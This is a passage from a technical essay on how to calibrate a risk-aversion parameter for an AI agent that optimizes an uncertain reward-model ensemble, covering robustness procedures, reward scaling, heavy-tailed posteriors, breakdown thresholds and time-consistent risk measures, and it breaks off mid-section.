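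Detectability also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. A developer might reasonably fear an error that is easy to detect but could cause a disaster before anyone checks for it. Anderson and colleagues call their test too simple by design, since it compares only two models, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and forces a decision after a fixed amount of data. They suggest also considering the losses from misspecification.

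It is better to calibrate a once for each setting, using a typical σ, than to recalibrate it for every response. Anderson and colleagues show that the same parameter value produces an easily detected adversary in one economy and a well-hidden one in another. They conclude that a parameter representing distrust should change with the environment, whereas one representing a taste for safety should stay fixed. But recalibrating a for every response changes the rule itself. Substituting a = 1.68/(σ√n) into the variance penalty aσ²/2 gives 0.84σ/√n, which is the standard-deviation rule and is not additive.

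Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object that the user has to solve the whole decision problem before finding out whether the chosen parameter was plausible, and then start again for the next problem. They instead limit the adversary in advance. For a test that wrongly rejects the agent's model 5% of the time and detects the alternative 80% of the time, the adversary may lower the mean by up to 2.49σ/√n. This is a hard limit, so it again leads to the standard-deviation rule. For output A, the agent would subtract 4.97/√n from the mean of 2, and would prefer A to B only with at least 99 observations.

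Their n counts future data, because the past data already went into building the model. A developer could likewise count the audits planned before the next retraining. But if one flaw affects every response, audits of unrelated prompts are not independent evidence about it, and a large n makes the agent overconfident.

### Trading the mean against the variance

None of these procedures measures how much expected reward the agent gives up by being cautious. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) plot the mean and variance of the reward at each level of robustness and let the user choose a point on the curve. Their robustness parameter δ is the same as a when the adversary's penalty is a KL divergence.

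A little robustness provably reduces the variance much more than the mean. The mean is flat at the decision that maximizes it, so a small step away lowers the mean in proportion to the square of the step. The variance usually isn't at its minimum there, so it falls in direct proportion to the step. The step is proportional to the risk parameter a, so when a is small, the mean falls in proportion to a² and the variance in proportion to a.

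Suppose an agent chooses how informal to be, on a scale x where the mean reward is 2x − x² and the standard deviation is 2x. A risk-neutral agent picks x = 1, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. An agent using the variance rule picks x = 1/(1 + 2a). At a = 0.05, its mean is 0.8% lower than the risk-neutral agent's and its variance is 17% lower. At a = 0.1, the mean is 2.8% lower and the variance is 31% lower. Each further increase in a gives up more mean reward per unit of variance removed.

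A and B don't have a flat peak. Suppose the agent gives A on a fraction w of prompts, and a single flaw determines whether its As are all good or all bad. The mean per prompt is 1.5 + 0.5w and the variance is 4w². Applying the variance rule to the policy as a whole gives w = 0.125/a, up to a maximum of 1.

| Share of A | Mean reward | Variance | Risk parameter a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 0.125 or less |
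| 75% | 1.875 | 2.25 | 0.167 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 1.625 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 1.5 | 0 | very large |

Each step down the table loses the same 0.125 points, but the variance falls by 1.75, then 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. A developer might reasonably stop at a = 0.25. Chatbots are usually trained with a KL penalty, which gives the training objective a flat peak, so the argument for a little caution applies to them.

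In practice the developer doesn't know the true mean and variance, so Gotoh and colleagues estimate the curve with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original data, with replacement, and find the best decision at each value of δ. They then compute the mean and variance of the reward each decision would earn on the original data. They repeat this many times and average the results. The final variance also includes how much the mean reward changes from one resample to the next.

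They applied this to three problems. In the first, a retailer decides how much stock to order when demand is usually low but sometimes very high. Because they simulated the demand, they could compare the bootstrap curve with the real one. The bootstrap curve's shape was closer to the real curve's with 50 data points than with 10.

The second problem was a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, with the log-likelihood as the reward. Setting δ = 0.2 improved the mean by 1.1% and cut the variance by 33%. At δ = 0.4, the mean was about the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower. Robustness can raise the mean because a cautious decision may depend less on chance features of a particular sample. However, Gotoh and colleagues prove that this benefit is small and disappears as the dataset grows.

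In the third, an investor divides money among ten industry portfolios using only 50 months of returns. Setting δ = 3 cut the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by only 0.07%. The mean was highest at δ = 0, so anyone who tuned δ on the mean alone would have chosen δ = 0 and missed this reduction in variance. Gotoh and colleagues recommend a δ between 2 and 5 for this problem.

They use the same problem to criticize the common shortcut of guarding against every model inside a 90%, 95% or 99% confidence set. These levels correspond to δ = 55, 58 and 63, all at the extremely conservative end of the curve, so a user who can choose only among them never sees the better options.

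*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this shortcut to reward modelling by having the agent choose the response whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound at a chosen significance level. If we treat A's distribution as normal, its one-sided 95% bound is 2 − 1.645 × 2 = −1.29, so the agent picks B. With the same mean, A would beat B only if its standard deviation were below 0.3. Estimating the size of the set more carefully may not help either. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, found that learning and calibrating the sets can make guarantees more reliable but does not automatically make the sets smaller or the decisions better.

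For a language model, the main drawback of the bootstrap is how much compute it takes. With 25 resamples and six values of a, the developer would have to fit the reward models 25 times and train 150 policies. Keeping a fixed pool of responses and letting each refitted ensemble pick the best one at each value of a takes much less compute, but it leaves out any new responses that training would produce. Resampling also can't reveal that annotators never saw a certain kind of response, or that they all overrated it, because every resample has the same flaw.

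### Sweeping over held-out labels

Most developers try several values. Miao and colleagues, for example, leave the user to tune the coefficient of their distance penalty. In a *sweep*, the developer trains a policy at each of several values of a, has trusted people judge the outputs, and keeps the value with the best results.

A sweep can correct for a badly calibrated posterior even if no one knows how it is miscalibrated. If the ensemble's standard deviation is half the true value, the variance rule needs a value of a four times as large, which a sweep can find. A sweep is also the only one of these procedures that measures true reward under optimization, which reveals mistakes that the whole ensemble shares.

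Suppose people judge each A to be worth either 3 or −2, as the ensemble does. A is then better than B on average if fewer than 30% of As are bad (worth −2). If the true share is 20%, the agent chooses A at every a below 0.21, with the same result, so the sweep can't distinguish 0 from 0.2. Narrowing the range further takes many prompts with different trade-offs between mean and uncertainty. The labels are noisy too. Among 25 labelled As, there is an 11% chance that eight or more are bad, which would make A look worse than B. With 100 labels, the chance that A looks worse than B is below 1%.

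The value of a that wins a sweep also tends to look better than it is, because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten values of a are equally good and the developer tests each on its own 25 labels, with a standard deviation of 2 per label. Each average has a standard error of 0.4, so the highest average overstates the true reward by about 0.6 points.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this leads to a bad choice. A *hyperparameter* is a setting, such as *a*, that the developer fixes before training. *Overtuning* happens when the value a search finally selects scores better on the validation data than an earlier leading value but does worse on new data. They reanalysed the search records from seven collections of machine learning experiments, leaving out runs where tuning had gained almost nothing. About 60% of the remaining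 runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the search ended with a setting that did worse on new data than the first one it had tried.

The problem was mild in some collections and severe in others, affecting more than half the runs, and small datasets were especially vulnerable. A sweep over six values of one parameter has fewer chances to overfit than the long searches in those experiments, but it also uses far fewer labels than most of those experiments did.

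*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) reports that no remedy is generally accepted. Reshuffling the split between training and validation data for each setting has worked in several studies, because the search can't then adapt to the quirks of one split. The equivalent for a sweep over a is to draw fresh prompts for each round. The developer should also try only a few widely spaced values, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and hold out some labels to compare the best one with a = 0.

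If several values perform too similarly to tell apart, the largest is usually the best choice. The frontier results suggest that, at least while a is small, a larger value lowers average reward only slightly and reduces the variance noticeably.

The sweep's metric matters as much as the number of labels. A sweep scored on average reward finds the a that best corrects the posterior's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well that a avoids rare disasters. Even if a disaster would lower the average, the labels may contain none. After 400 labels with no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% at the 95% confidence level, or 7,500 disasters in a million responses.

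*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the size of the adversary's set by how often the robust guarantee holds on batches of validation data, rather than by the average. For a reward model, the guarantee would hold for a batch if the batch's average true reward were at least the value the agent assigned.

Suppose the developer wants this to be true for 90% of batches of A. With ten responses per batch, up to four may be bad, so the value must be no more than 1.0. This requires a = 0.38, and the agent picks B. With 40 responses per batch, up to 11 may be bad, so a = 0.16 is enough and the agent picks A. The developer now has to choose a batch size instead of choosing a directly. That is still progress if the batch corresponds to something real, such as the number of answers that go out before anyone reviews them.

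### Matching the procedure to the situation

In this example, the KL-tied value is about a hundred times as large as the others, and its main advantage is that it needs no extra information. A developer with some trusted labels can do better by using the ruin budget or the detection test to set a starting value, then sweeping from a third of that value to three times it. If the best value is at the edge of that range, the posterior is probably miscalibrated, and recalibrating it is likely to help more than widening the sweep.

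| Situation | Procedure | Value of a for the A/B example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can state a tolerable total loss, and errors are roughly independent | Ruin budget | 0.23 (u = 20) or 0.15 (u = 30) | Shared errors break the guarantee |
| No labels or loss budget, and a well-calibrated posterior | a = 1/β | 20 (β = 0.05) | Far too cautious when β is small |
| A known number of audits, too few for a sweep | Detection-error probability | 0.21 (16 audits, 20% error) | Ignores how harmful an error would be |
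| Refitting is cheap, and stable results matter as well as the average | Bootstrap frontier | About 0.25 (half the responses are A) | Can't reveal gaps in the original data |
| Hundreds of trusted labels on the trained policies' own outputs | Held-out sweep | Anything below 0.21, if 20% of As are bad | Overfits small samples and misses rare disasters |

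## Reward scale, heavy tails and the largest usable parameter

The unit of a is one over reward, so a value that works well with one reward model can fail with another. Under the entropic rule with a = 0.1, output A is worth 1.78 and output B is worth 1.5, so the agent prefers A. If the developer multiplies every score by ten without changing a, A's value falls to −4.2 and B's rises to 15, so the agent switches to B.

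Write CE_a(r) for the entropic value of an uncertain reward r. For any positive constant c,

CE_a(c·r) = c · CE_{ca}(r).

Multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect on the agent's choices as raising a from 0.1 to 1. The variance rule has the same problem, because variance grows with the square of the scale.

Reward models differ in scale partly because of label noise and training time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair on which annotators agree 95% of the time has a reward gap of 2.9 points. If a new group of annotators mislabels one pair in ten at random, agreement falls to 86% and the gap to 1.8 points. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant above one makes the recorded choices more probable, so the scores keep growing with further training until regularization or early stopping limits them.

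### Three ways to handle the scale

If the new scores are c times the old ones, the developer can keep the trained policy the same by dividing a by c and multiplying the KL coefficient β by c. This requires a single constant to relate the two models' scores. If the new model also ranks some responses differently, c is only an average.

The developer can also normalize all scores by dividing them by their standard deviation over a fixed set of reference responses. The value of a then carries over, provided the reference set stays the same. If the developer instead divides by the standard deviation of each training batch, the scale can change during training. When that standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 as the policy settles into one style, a one-point gap in raw score grows from 0.5 to 2 normalized points, which has the same effect as quadrupling a. Normalizing each prompt separately loses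 even more information about scale, because a prompt where all the responses are about equally good then counts as much as one where a bad response does serious harm.

The remaining option is a rule whose parameter has no units, such as the standard-deviation rule or *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst fraction ε of the posterior. With ε = 50%, the worst half of output A's ten scores consists of two scores of −2 and three of 3, so A's CVaR is 1.0 and the agent picks B. With ε = 90%, A's CVaR is 1.89 and the agent picks A. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither choice.

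*Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density* (Wang, 1996) reports a result by Reich (1986) that the exponential premium and other insurance premiums based on utility theory do not combine translation invariance with *scale invariance*, which means that doubling a loss doubles the premium. Among certainty equivalents, only the mean and the entropic rule are translation-invariant, and the entropic rule is not scale-invariant.

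*Premium Calculation for Fat-Tailed Risk* (Gay, 2005) derives a scale-invariant premium, E[X^(α+1)]^(1/(α+1)), where α measures risk aversion. Like logarithmic utility, the premium is not translation-invariant, so it is a poor fit for reward models.

Wang gets both properties by abandoning expected utility. Wang's *distortion* rules, which include CVaR, leave the payoffs unchanged and raise the probabilities of bad outcomes. Tsanakas and Desli (2003), in *Risk Measures and Theories of Choice*, explain a drawback of scale-free rules, which is that they treat two different kinds of doubling alike. Doubling every loss can mean a change of units, such as a new currency, which should not affect any decision. It can also mean that the insurer has taken on twice as much of the same risk, and a very large loss may be more than twice as hard to survive.

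The stakes double when twice as many responses depend on the same flaw. Suppose one flaw determines the value of n copies of output A, and the agent applies its rule to their total. Under the entropic rule with a = 0.1, the agent prefers A to B for one or two copies and switches to B at three. Under CVaR with ε = 90%, it prefers A for any number of copies, because the CVaR of the total is always n × 1.89.

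Tsanakas and Desli also criticize the exponential premium for charging almost nothing for small risks. At a = 0.1, the entropic rule values output A 11% below its mean, but only 1% below if A's scores are a tenth as large. They propose distorting the probabilities before applying the exponential formula, which gives the developer two parameters to set. If the distortion raises the probability of A's low scores from 20% to 25%, the reductions become 25% at full size and 14% at a tenth of that size.

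| Rule | Same choices after shifting the zero | Same choices after changing the unit | Penalty grows faster than the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic | yes | no | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | yes |
| Standard deviation | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | no |
| Gay's power premium | no | yes | no |

Keeping the entropic rule and converting its parameter a seems best when the developer can estimate c, because they can then adjust a when the units change and leave it alone when the stakes actually rise. CVaR is safer if nobody will maintain the conversion.

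### Neurotic breakdown

Even on a fixed scale, *a* can be too large to use. For some uncertain rewards, the entropic rule gives every option a value of minus infinity once *a* passes a threshold, so the agent has no basis for choosing. The mathematician Peter Whittle called this "neurotic breakdown". *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of lecture notes, gives Whittle's simplest example.

An object is a distance x from its target. A push of size u moves it to x − u, and then a random disturbance w, normal with mean zero and variance Σ, moves it again. The cost is

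C = ½[R u² + S(x − u + w)²],

where R is the price of effort and S is the price of missing the target. Treating −C as the reward, a risk-averse agent minimizes (1/a) log E[exp(aC)].

For large w, exp(aC) grows like exp(aSw²/2), while the probability density of w shrinks like exp(−w²/(2Σ)). The average is finite only if the density shrinks faster, which requires

a < 1/(SΣ).

This condition does not depend on the push u, because changing u adds a term proportional to w to the exponent, and for large w the w² term is bigger. Above the critical value, the cost is therefore infinite for every push.

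When a is below its critical value, the best push is u = Sx/(S + R(1 − aSΣ)). The table uses x = 10, R = S = 1 and Σ = 4, so the critical value is 0.25. The third column gives the disturbance that an adversary would choose if it were penalized for choosing unlikely ones. Whittle called this adversary the "phantom other".

| Risk parameter a | Best push | Adversary's disturbance | Certainty-equivalent cost |
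|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 33.8 |
| 0.2 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 45.7 |
| 0.24 | 9.62 | 9.23 | 54.8 |
| 0.25 or more | none | unlimited | infinite |

At a = 0.24, the agent plans for a disturbance of 4.6 standard deviations. From 0.25 on, a larger disturbance always raises the cost by at least as much as it raises the adversary's penalty, so there is no worst case to plan for. This limit is hard to foresee from the cost, which is still only 66 at a = 0.2499. *Risk Sensitive Utility* also states a higher critical value, (1/S + 1/R)/Σ, at which the formula for the best push becomes infinite. That value would be 0.5 here, but the cost is already infinite at 0.25.

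The risk-averse agent in this example acts more aggressively than the risk-neutral one. *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* (Vitale, 2013) finds the same pattern in monetary policy, where a risk-averse central bank changes interest rates more aggressively to keep inflation stable. Risk aversion can therefore call for stronger action when inaction would leave the agent exposed to risk.

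With many disturbances, the one with the most harmful combination of size and cost sets the limit. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) states this as a condition on the largest eigenvalue of a cost matrix. A single highly uncertain, high-stakes feature is enough to lower the largest usable value of *a* for the whole agent.

Extra caution can stop being worthwhile well before breakdown. In a worked example from Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, raising the risk parameter from 0 to 1.25 increases the average cost by 4.5% and cuts its standard deviation by 8.4%. Going from 1.25 to 2 increases the average cost by another 15% and cuts the standard deviation by only 1.9%.

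### The link to H-infinity control

Engineers reach the same limit through *H-infinity control*. This method treats the disturbance as an adversary's input with limited energy, as *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) explains, and looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost. The *H-infinity norm* is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy.

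Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that among the controllers that keep the H∞ norm below a given bound, the one that maximizes a certain entropy integral is also the best long-run controller for a risk-sensitive agent. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, restate a companion result that the risk-sensitive cost is finite only for stabilizing controllers whose norm is below this bound, which equals 1/√a.

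In the pushing example, a disturbance of one standard deviation shifts the weighted output by √(SΣ) = 2, so the condition is 2 < 1/√a, or a < 0.25, as before. Because the agent chooses its push before the disturbance arrives, it can't reduce this amplification. In a repeated task, the agent can respond to earlier disturbances, and some controllers amplify less than others. If the lowest achievable norm is γ, then a must stay below 1/γ².

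The norm also measures how much error in the model a controller can tolerate. If it is below 1/√a, the system remains stable even when an unmodelled part of the world feeds its output back in as a disturbance, provided that part amplifies signals by less than √a. Choosing a larger a therefore means requiring protection against larger modelling errors. Breakdown is the point where no controller can provide the required protection.

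Zhang and colleagues also prove that the cost can stay finite as a controller approaches the edge of the permitted set, so an algorithm that only reduces the cost can leave the set. Two of the three training methods they studied stay inside it without an explicit constraint. The choice of algorithm therefore matters when a is near its limit.

### Tails of the reward posterior

Uncertainty about the reward can also cause breakdown. Suppose users have an ideal answer length that the agent doesn't know, and the reward is −½S times the squared difference between the answer's length and the ideal. If the posterior over the ideal length is normal with variance Σ, the same calculation applies, and every answer length has a value of minus infinity above a = 1/(SΣ). This happens because the reward depends on the square of a normal variable, which has a longer tail than the variable itself.

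The entropic value is finite only if the probability of very low rewards shrinks faster than exp(−a r) grows. This holds for every a if the posterior is normal, but only for a below some threshold if the lower tail is exponential. Suppose a response is worth 4 minus an exponentially distributed shortfall that averages 2. Its mean and standard deviation are both 2, the same as output A's. Its entropic value is 4 + (1/a) log(1 − 2a), which is 1.77 at a = 0.1 and −0.02 at a = 0.4. At a = 0.5 it is minus infinity, while A's is 0.65.

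With a power-law tail, the probability of a reward below −x shrinks like x^(−d) for some exponent d. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so no positive a is small enough to use. Gay points out that the exponential premium does not exist for claims with such tails, and Gerber calls a risk with an infinite premium *uninsurable*. Tsanakas and Desli note that the ruin bound assumes exponentially bounded tails, so it fails here too.

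| Lower tail of the posterior | Entropic rule | Variance and standard-deviation rules | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded or normal | finite for every a | finite | finite |
| Exponential, average size s | finite for a < 1/s | finite | finite |
| Power law, exponent d | never finite for a > 0 | finite if d > 2 | finite if d > 1 |

Power-law tails arise easily. Suppose a developer treats the scores of five ensemble members as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. Under the standard uninformative prior, the next member's score follows a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with d = 4. Accounting for uncertainty about the variance therefore leaves the response with no finite risk-adjusted value at any a > 0. The usual shortcut, plugging in the estimated variance, gives a finite value only because it ignores this uncertainty.

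The prior matters most for unfamiliar responses. If no comparison gives information about the value of a feature, such as lava in "Inverse Reward Design", the posterior for that value has the same tail as the prior. A Bayesian last layer with a normal prior gives any single response a finite risk-adjusted value, however large the risk-aversion parameter, but this follows from the developer's choice of prior and is not evidence that disasters are rare.

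A finite CVaR score does not guarantee adequate caution either. Wang compares two losses that both average 1. One is 4 with probability 25% and otherwise 0, and the other has a power-law tail and infinite variance. Wang sets seven distortion rules to score the first loss at 1.3 and finds that only one scores the second higher. CVaR set the same way scores the second at 1.28, because it multiplies the probability of any extreme loss by at most 1.3. The exception raises tail probabilities to the power 0.81, which turns one in a million into about one in 73,000.

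A developer could instead put a floor under the reward, which makes the entropic value finite for every a. The result may then depend mainly on where the floor is set. Suppose a response is worth 2 except for a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is worth only the floor. At a = 0.21, its value is 1.95 if the floor is −20, −6.9 if it is −50, and −56 if it is −100. The developer can't tell from a few hundred labels which floor is right. Gay notes that insurers struggle to estimate tails even when they pool claims across a whole country. The floor also limits how much harm the agent counts but not how much occurs, whereas a cap on an insurance policy limits what the insurer pays.

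Ensembles hide the problem because an average of exp(−a r) over a finite number of scores is always finite, and the computed value can never fall below the lowest score. In the exponential example with a = 0.6, the true value is minus infinity, but the lowest of five draws averages −0.6, the lowest of ten −1.9 and the lowest of 100 −6.4. A five-member ensemble therefore gives an unremarkable value. The problem shows up when the developer adds members and the computed value keeps falling, on average.

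### Computing exponentiated values

Even a finite value can be hard to compute. When β = 0.05, setting a = 1/β gives a = 20, and a score of −5 then requires exp(100), which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. For an ensemble, the developer can avoid this by subtracting the lowest score from every score before taking exponentials and adding it back at the end, which leaves the result unchanged.

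An agent that learns over many steps has a harder problem, because it trains a network to predict the exponentiated total reward. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) demonstrates this on CartPole, a standard task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. With a total reward of 500 and a = 1, the network would have to predict exp(−500), or about 10^(−217). The predictions and training gradients were close to zero for risk-averse settings and enormous for risk-seeking ones. Only one of the four settings tested led to an optimal policy.

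Granados and Pacheco have the network predict the exponent instead of the exponential. The gradient still contains a factor of the form eˣ(eˣ − eʸ), where x is the prediction and y is its target. They rewrite this factor as a bounded term between −1 and 1 multiplied by a single exponential, which can be large or small, then normalize that exponential across each batch and clip it. With these changes, all four settings produced optimal CartPole policies. In three simulated robot tasks, their agent avoided the regions with noisy rewards and outperformed an earlier method that learned exponentiated values directly.

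They caution that their fixes may not stabilize training in every setting. Clipping can also hide a breakdown, since it replaces an infinite value with a finite one. The experiments used random rewards, but the same arithmetic applies when the reward model is uncertain.

### Checks when the reward model changes

Before switching to a new reward model, a developer can run four checks:

1. Score a fixed set of response pairs with both models and compare the reward differences within pairs. The ratio of their standard deviations estimates c. Divide a by c and multiply β by c. If the two sets of differences are only weakly correlated, no conversion will work and a needs a new sweep.
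2. Pick the better response in each pair with the penalty on and off, under both models. If the penalty reverses far more choices under the new model, either the conversion is wrong or the new ensemble disagrees more.
3. Recompute the values at half and double the chosen a, and again with half the ensemble. Then find how much of the average of exp(−a r) comes from the lowest-scoring member. If that member supplies most of it, the penalty rests on a single score.
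4. If the posterior has a known formula, calculate the critical value and keep a well below it. For a power-law tail, use CVaR or justify a floor explicitly.

After the switch, the developer should keep the normalizing constants fixed and repeat the third check on the current policy's responses, because training may have moved the policy toward responses with longer tails. It also helps to log how often clipping or the floor takes effect, because if either does so often, the agent is no longer optimizing the rule the developer chose.

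## Applying the penalty over many steps

A chatbot that writes a single reply applies its penalty once, but an agent on a long task applies it again each time it reconsiders its plan in light of new information. Under some penalty formulas, the agent will come to prefer a different plan partway through. A formula is *time-consistent* if a plan that is best under it now is still best under it later.

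### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose a request is equally likely to be easy or hard. An easy request earns a reward of 10 whatever the agent does. On a hard one, the agent can give output A, which eight of ten reward models score at 3 and the other two at −2, or output B, which all ten score at 1.5. The agent uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) with ε = 50%, so it values a plan at the average of the worst half of its outcomes.

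| Plan for a hard request | Value before the agent sees the request | Value once it knows the request is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Give A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Give B | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Before the agent sees the request, the worst half of the possible outcomes are exactly those in which the request is hard, so the plan to give A is worth A's mean score. Once the agent knows that the request is hard, it calculates CVaR over A's scores alone and gets 1.0. The agent therefore plans to give A and then gives B, although the plan already covered the case of a hard request. By its original standard, the switch loses half a point, so at the start it would give up as much as half a point to bind itself to the plan.

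Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, define time-consistency by the equation

V_t(r) = V_t(V_{t+1}(r)),

where V_t is the value that the agent assigns at step t. In words, the agent can replace an uncertain future with the value it will assign to that future tomorrow, and today's value stays the same. They show that this is equivalent to a condition on rankings: if one plan will be at least as good as another in every situation tomorrow, it must be at least as good today. CVaR violates that condition here. Tomorrow the plan to give B will tie on easy requests and win on hard ones, yet today the plan to give A ranks higher.

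In *Dynamic risk measures*, Acciaio and Penner (2009) call this strong time-consistency and identify it with the principle behind dynamic programming, which finds the best plan by working backward from the last step. They also describe weaker versions. One requires only that a position acceptable in every scenario tomorrow be acceptable today. Another ensures that a regulator is always cautious when updating a risk assessment. These may be enough for setting a bank's capital, but an agent that plans by working backward needs the strong version.

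The entropic rule has this property. The average of exp(−a r) is a sum over the easy and hard cases, and the easy case contributes the same amount under both plans, so only the hard case affects the ranking. At a = 0.1 the agent chooses A both before and after it sees the request, and at a = 0.5 it chooses B both times. This is iterativity, a property actuaries look for in a premium, applied to steps in time.

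### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

In 2009, Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that, under certain assumptions, a time-consistent rule must be the entropic rule with the same a at every step. The theorem covers translation-invariant rules that never give a better reward a lower value, and whose value falls whenever a loss becomes possible without any offsetting gain. It also assumes that the value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final outcome, and that new randomness can arrive at every step. The entropic family here includes the mean (a = 0), the worst case (infinite a), and risk-seeking versions with a negative a.

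The original proof used an unlimited number of steps. Beiglböck and colleagues show that two are enough. If we assume some continuity, which their proof doesn't need, we can see why the result holds:

1. Take two uncertain rewards, X and Y, that the agent values equally. A coin flip gives the agent either X or some third reward, Z. If the agent sees the coin before anything else happens, time-consistency lets us replace X with its value. Swapping X for Y therefore leaves the value of the whole gamble unchanged.
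2. Because only the distribution of the final outcome matters, the same must be true when the agent sees nothing until the end.
3. This is the main condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The agent must therefore be averaging some utility function v and converting the result back into a sure reward.
4. As with insurance premiums, translation invariance then leaves only a linear or exponential v.

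Under the theorem, a developer who also wants scale invariance would have to choose between the mean and the worst case. Changing the unit of reward rescales a, and the only values that stay the same are zero, which gives the mean, and infinity, which gives the worst case.

### Letting the timing of information matter

The easiest assumption to give up is that a gamble's value depends only on the distribution of its final outcome. Suppose two gambles each pay 1 with the same probability, but the agent learns the result of one after the first step and the result of the other at the end. Under Kupper and Schachermayer's assumption, the agent must value them equally. Beiglböck and colleagues replace it with *adapted law invariance*, under which the value may depend only on the distribution and on when information arrives.

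This admits many more rules. With a technical continuity condition, they prove that the time-consistent ones are exactly those that work backward and apply a one-step rule at each stage:

V_t = ρ_t(distribution of V_{t+1}, given what the agent knows at step t).

Each ρ_t can be any sensible rule that depends only on a distribution, and it can differ from step to step. If the developer also wants scale invariance and credit for diversification, each ρ_t must be the worst case over a set of weighted averages of CVaRs. The simplest example is *nested* CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step to the next step's value. In the example with easy and hard requests, the plan to give A has a nested CVaR of 1.0 and the plan to give B has one of 1.5, so the agent plans to give B and later does.

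The drawback of the nested calculation is that information can change the value of a plan even when the agent can't act on it. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, gives the example of a traveller on a road that takes 10 minutes in normal traffic. One day in ten the road is busy, and the trip takes anywhere from 20 to 80 minutes. The worst half of all trips averages 18 minutes. If the traveller hears a traffic report just before leaving, the nested calculation gives 21 minutes for the same trips. The entropic value is the same with or without the report.

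The gap grows with the number of steps. Suppose each of ten steps adds or subtracts 1 point with equal probability. CVaR of the total, with ε = 50%, is about −2.5. Nested CVaR with the same ε is −10, because it counts only the worse result at every step. The chance of ten bad results in a row is 1 in 1,024. A developer who nests CVaR should therefore choose a much larger ε than for a single decision, and change it when the number of steps changes.

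### Discounting and fading caution

Many agents *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This interacts with the entropic rule in a way that is easy to miss. Write Y for the total reward from step t onward, discounted back to step t. Seen from the start, it counts as γ^t · Y. The scaling rule for entropic values then gives

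CE_a(γ^t · Y) = γ^t · CE_{aγ^t}(Y).

If the errors at different steps are independent, an agent with initial risk parameter a behaves at step t as if its parameter were aγ^t. With γ = 0.99, 37% of the original caution is left after 100 steps, and with γ = 0.95, only 0.6%. An agent that starts at a = 0.5 and faces a new choice between A and B at every step chooses B at first and switches to A after about 87 steps, although neither output has changed.

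This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a stays constant when the agent measures every reward in step-0 units. But the agent's preferences can reverse over time if it restarts the discounting at every step and applies the full a each time. Osogami illustrates this with two possible bills and a discount factor of 0.92 a year. The first bill is for $1,000 in a year, with probability 30%, and the second is for $2,000 in two years, with probability 10%. With a = 0.001 per dollar, the second bill is slightly preferable today, equivalent to a sure cost of $367, against $373 for the first. Just before the first year ends, with no new information about either bill, the first is preferable, at $415 against $425 for the second.

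So a discounting agent that sticks to its original standard needs a policy that changes over time. In *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove that if the agent has finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a finite number of steps. This happens because the risk parameter at step t, aγ^t, keeps shrinking, and once it is small enough, one fixed policy is optimal for both this agent and a risk-neutral one. With infinitely many states, the policy may never stop changing.

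Their example is a lottery with a prize of 7 that the agent plays repeatedly. Each time, it can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. Each play takes two steps. With a = 1 and γ = 0.95, the best policy is to take the 1 in the first four plays and pay for the better odds after that. This policy is worth 22.8, while the best policy that never changes is worth 21.4. With γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives a switch after 20 plays.

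Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove a similar fading for a wide class of smooth utility functions and bound the loss from ignoring risk altogether after some step T. For the entropic rule, the loss is at most

a · Δ² · D²/8,

where Δ is the range of the reward at a single step and D is the sum of the discount weights from T onward. With a = 0.1, a range of 5 and γ = 0.99, ignoring risk after step 515 loses at most 0.1 points.

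They also tested how resetting the clock affects performance, using *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Under this scheme, even a risk-neutral agent changes its plans if it resets the clock. Across 50 Atari games, agents that kept to one clock outperformed agents that reset it in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. Much of the advantage remained when the resetting agents could also see how much time had passed. The inconsistency here comes from the discounting, so the result is weak evidence about risk penalties, but it shows that an inconsistent objective can hurt learning in practice.

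### A recursive rule with constant caution

A developer can stop the fading by putting the risk parameter inside the recursion:

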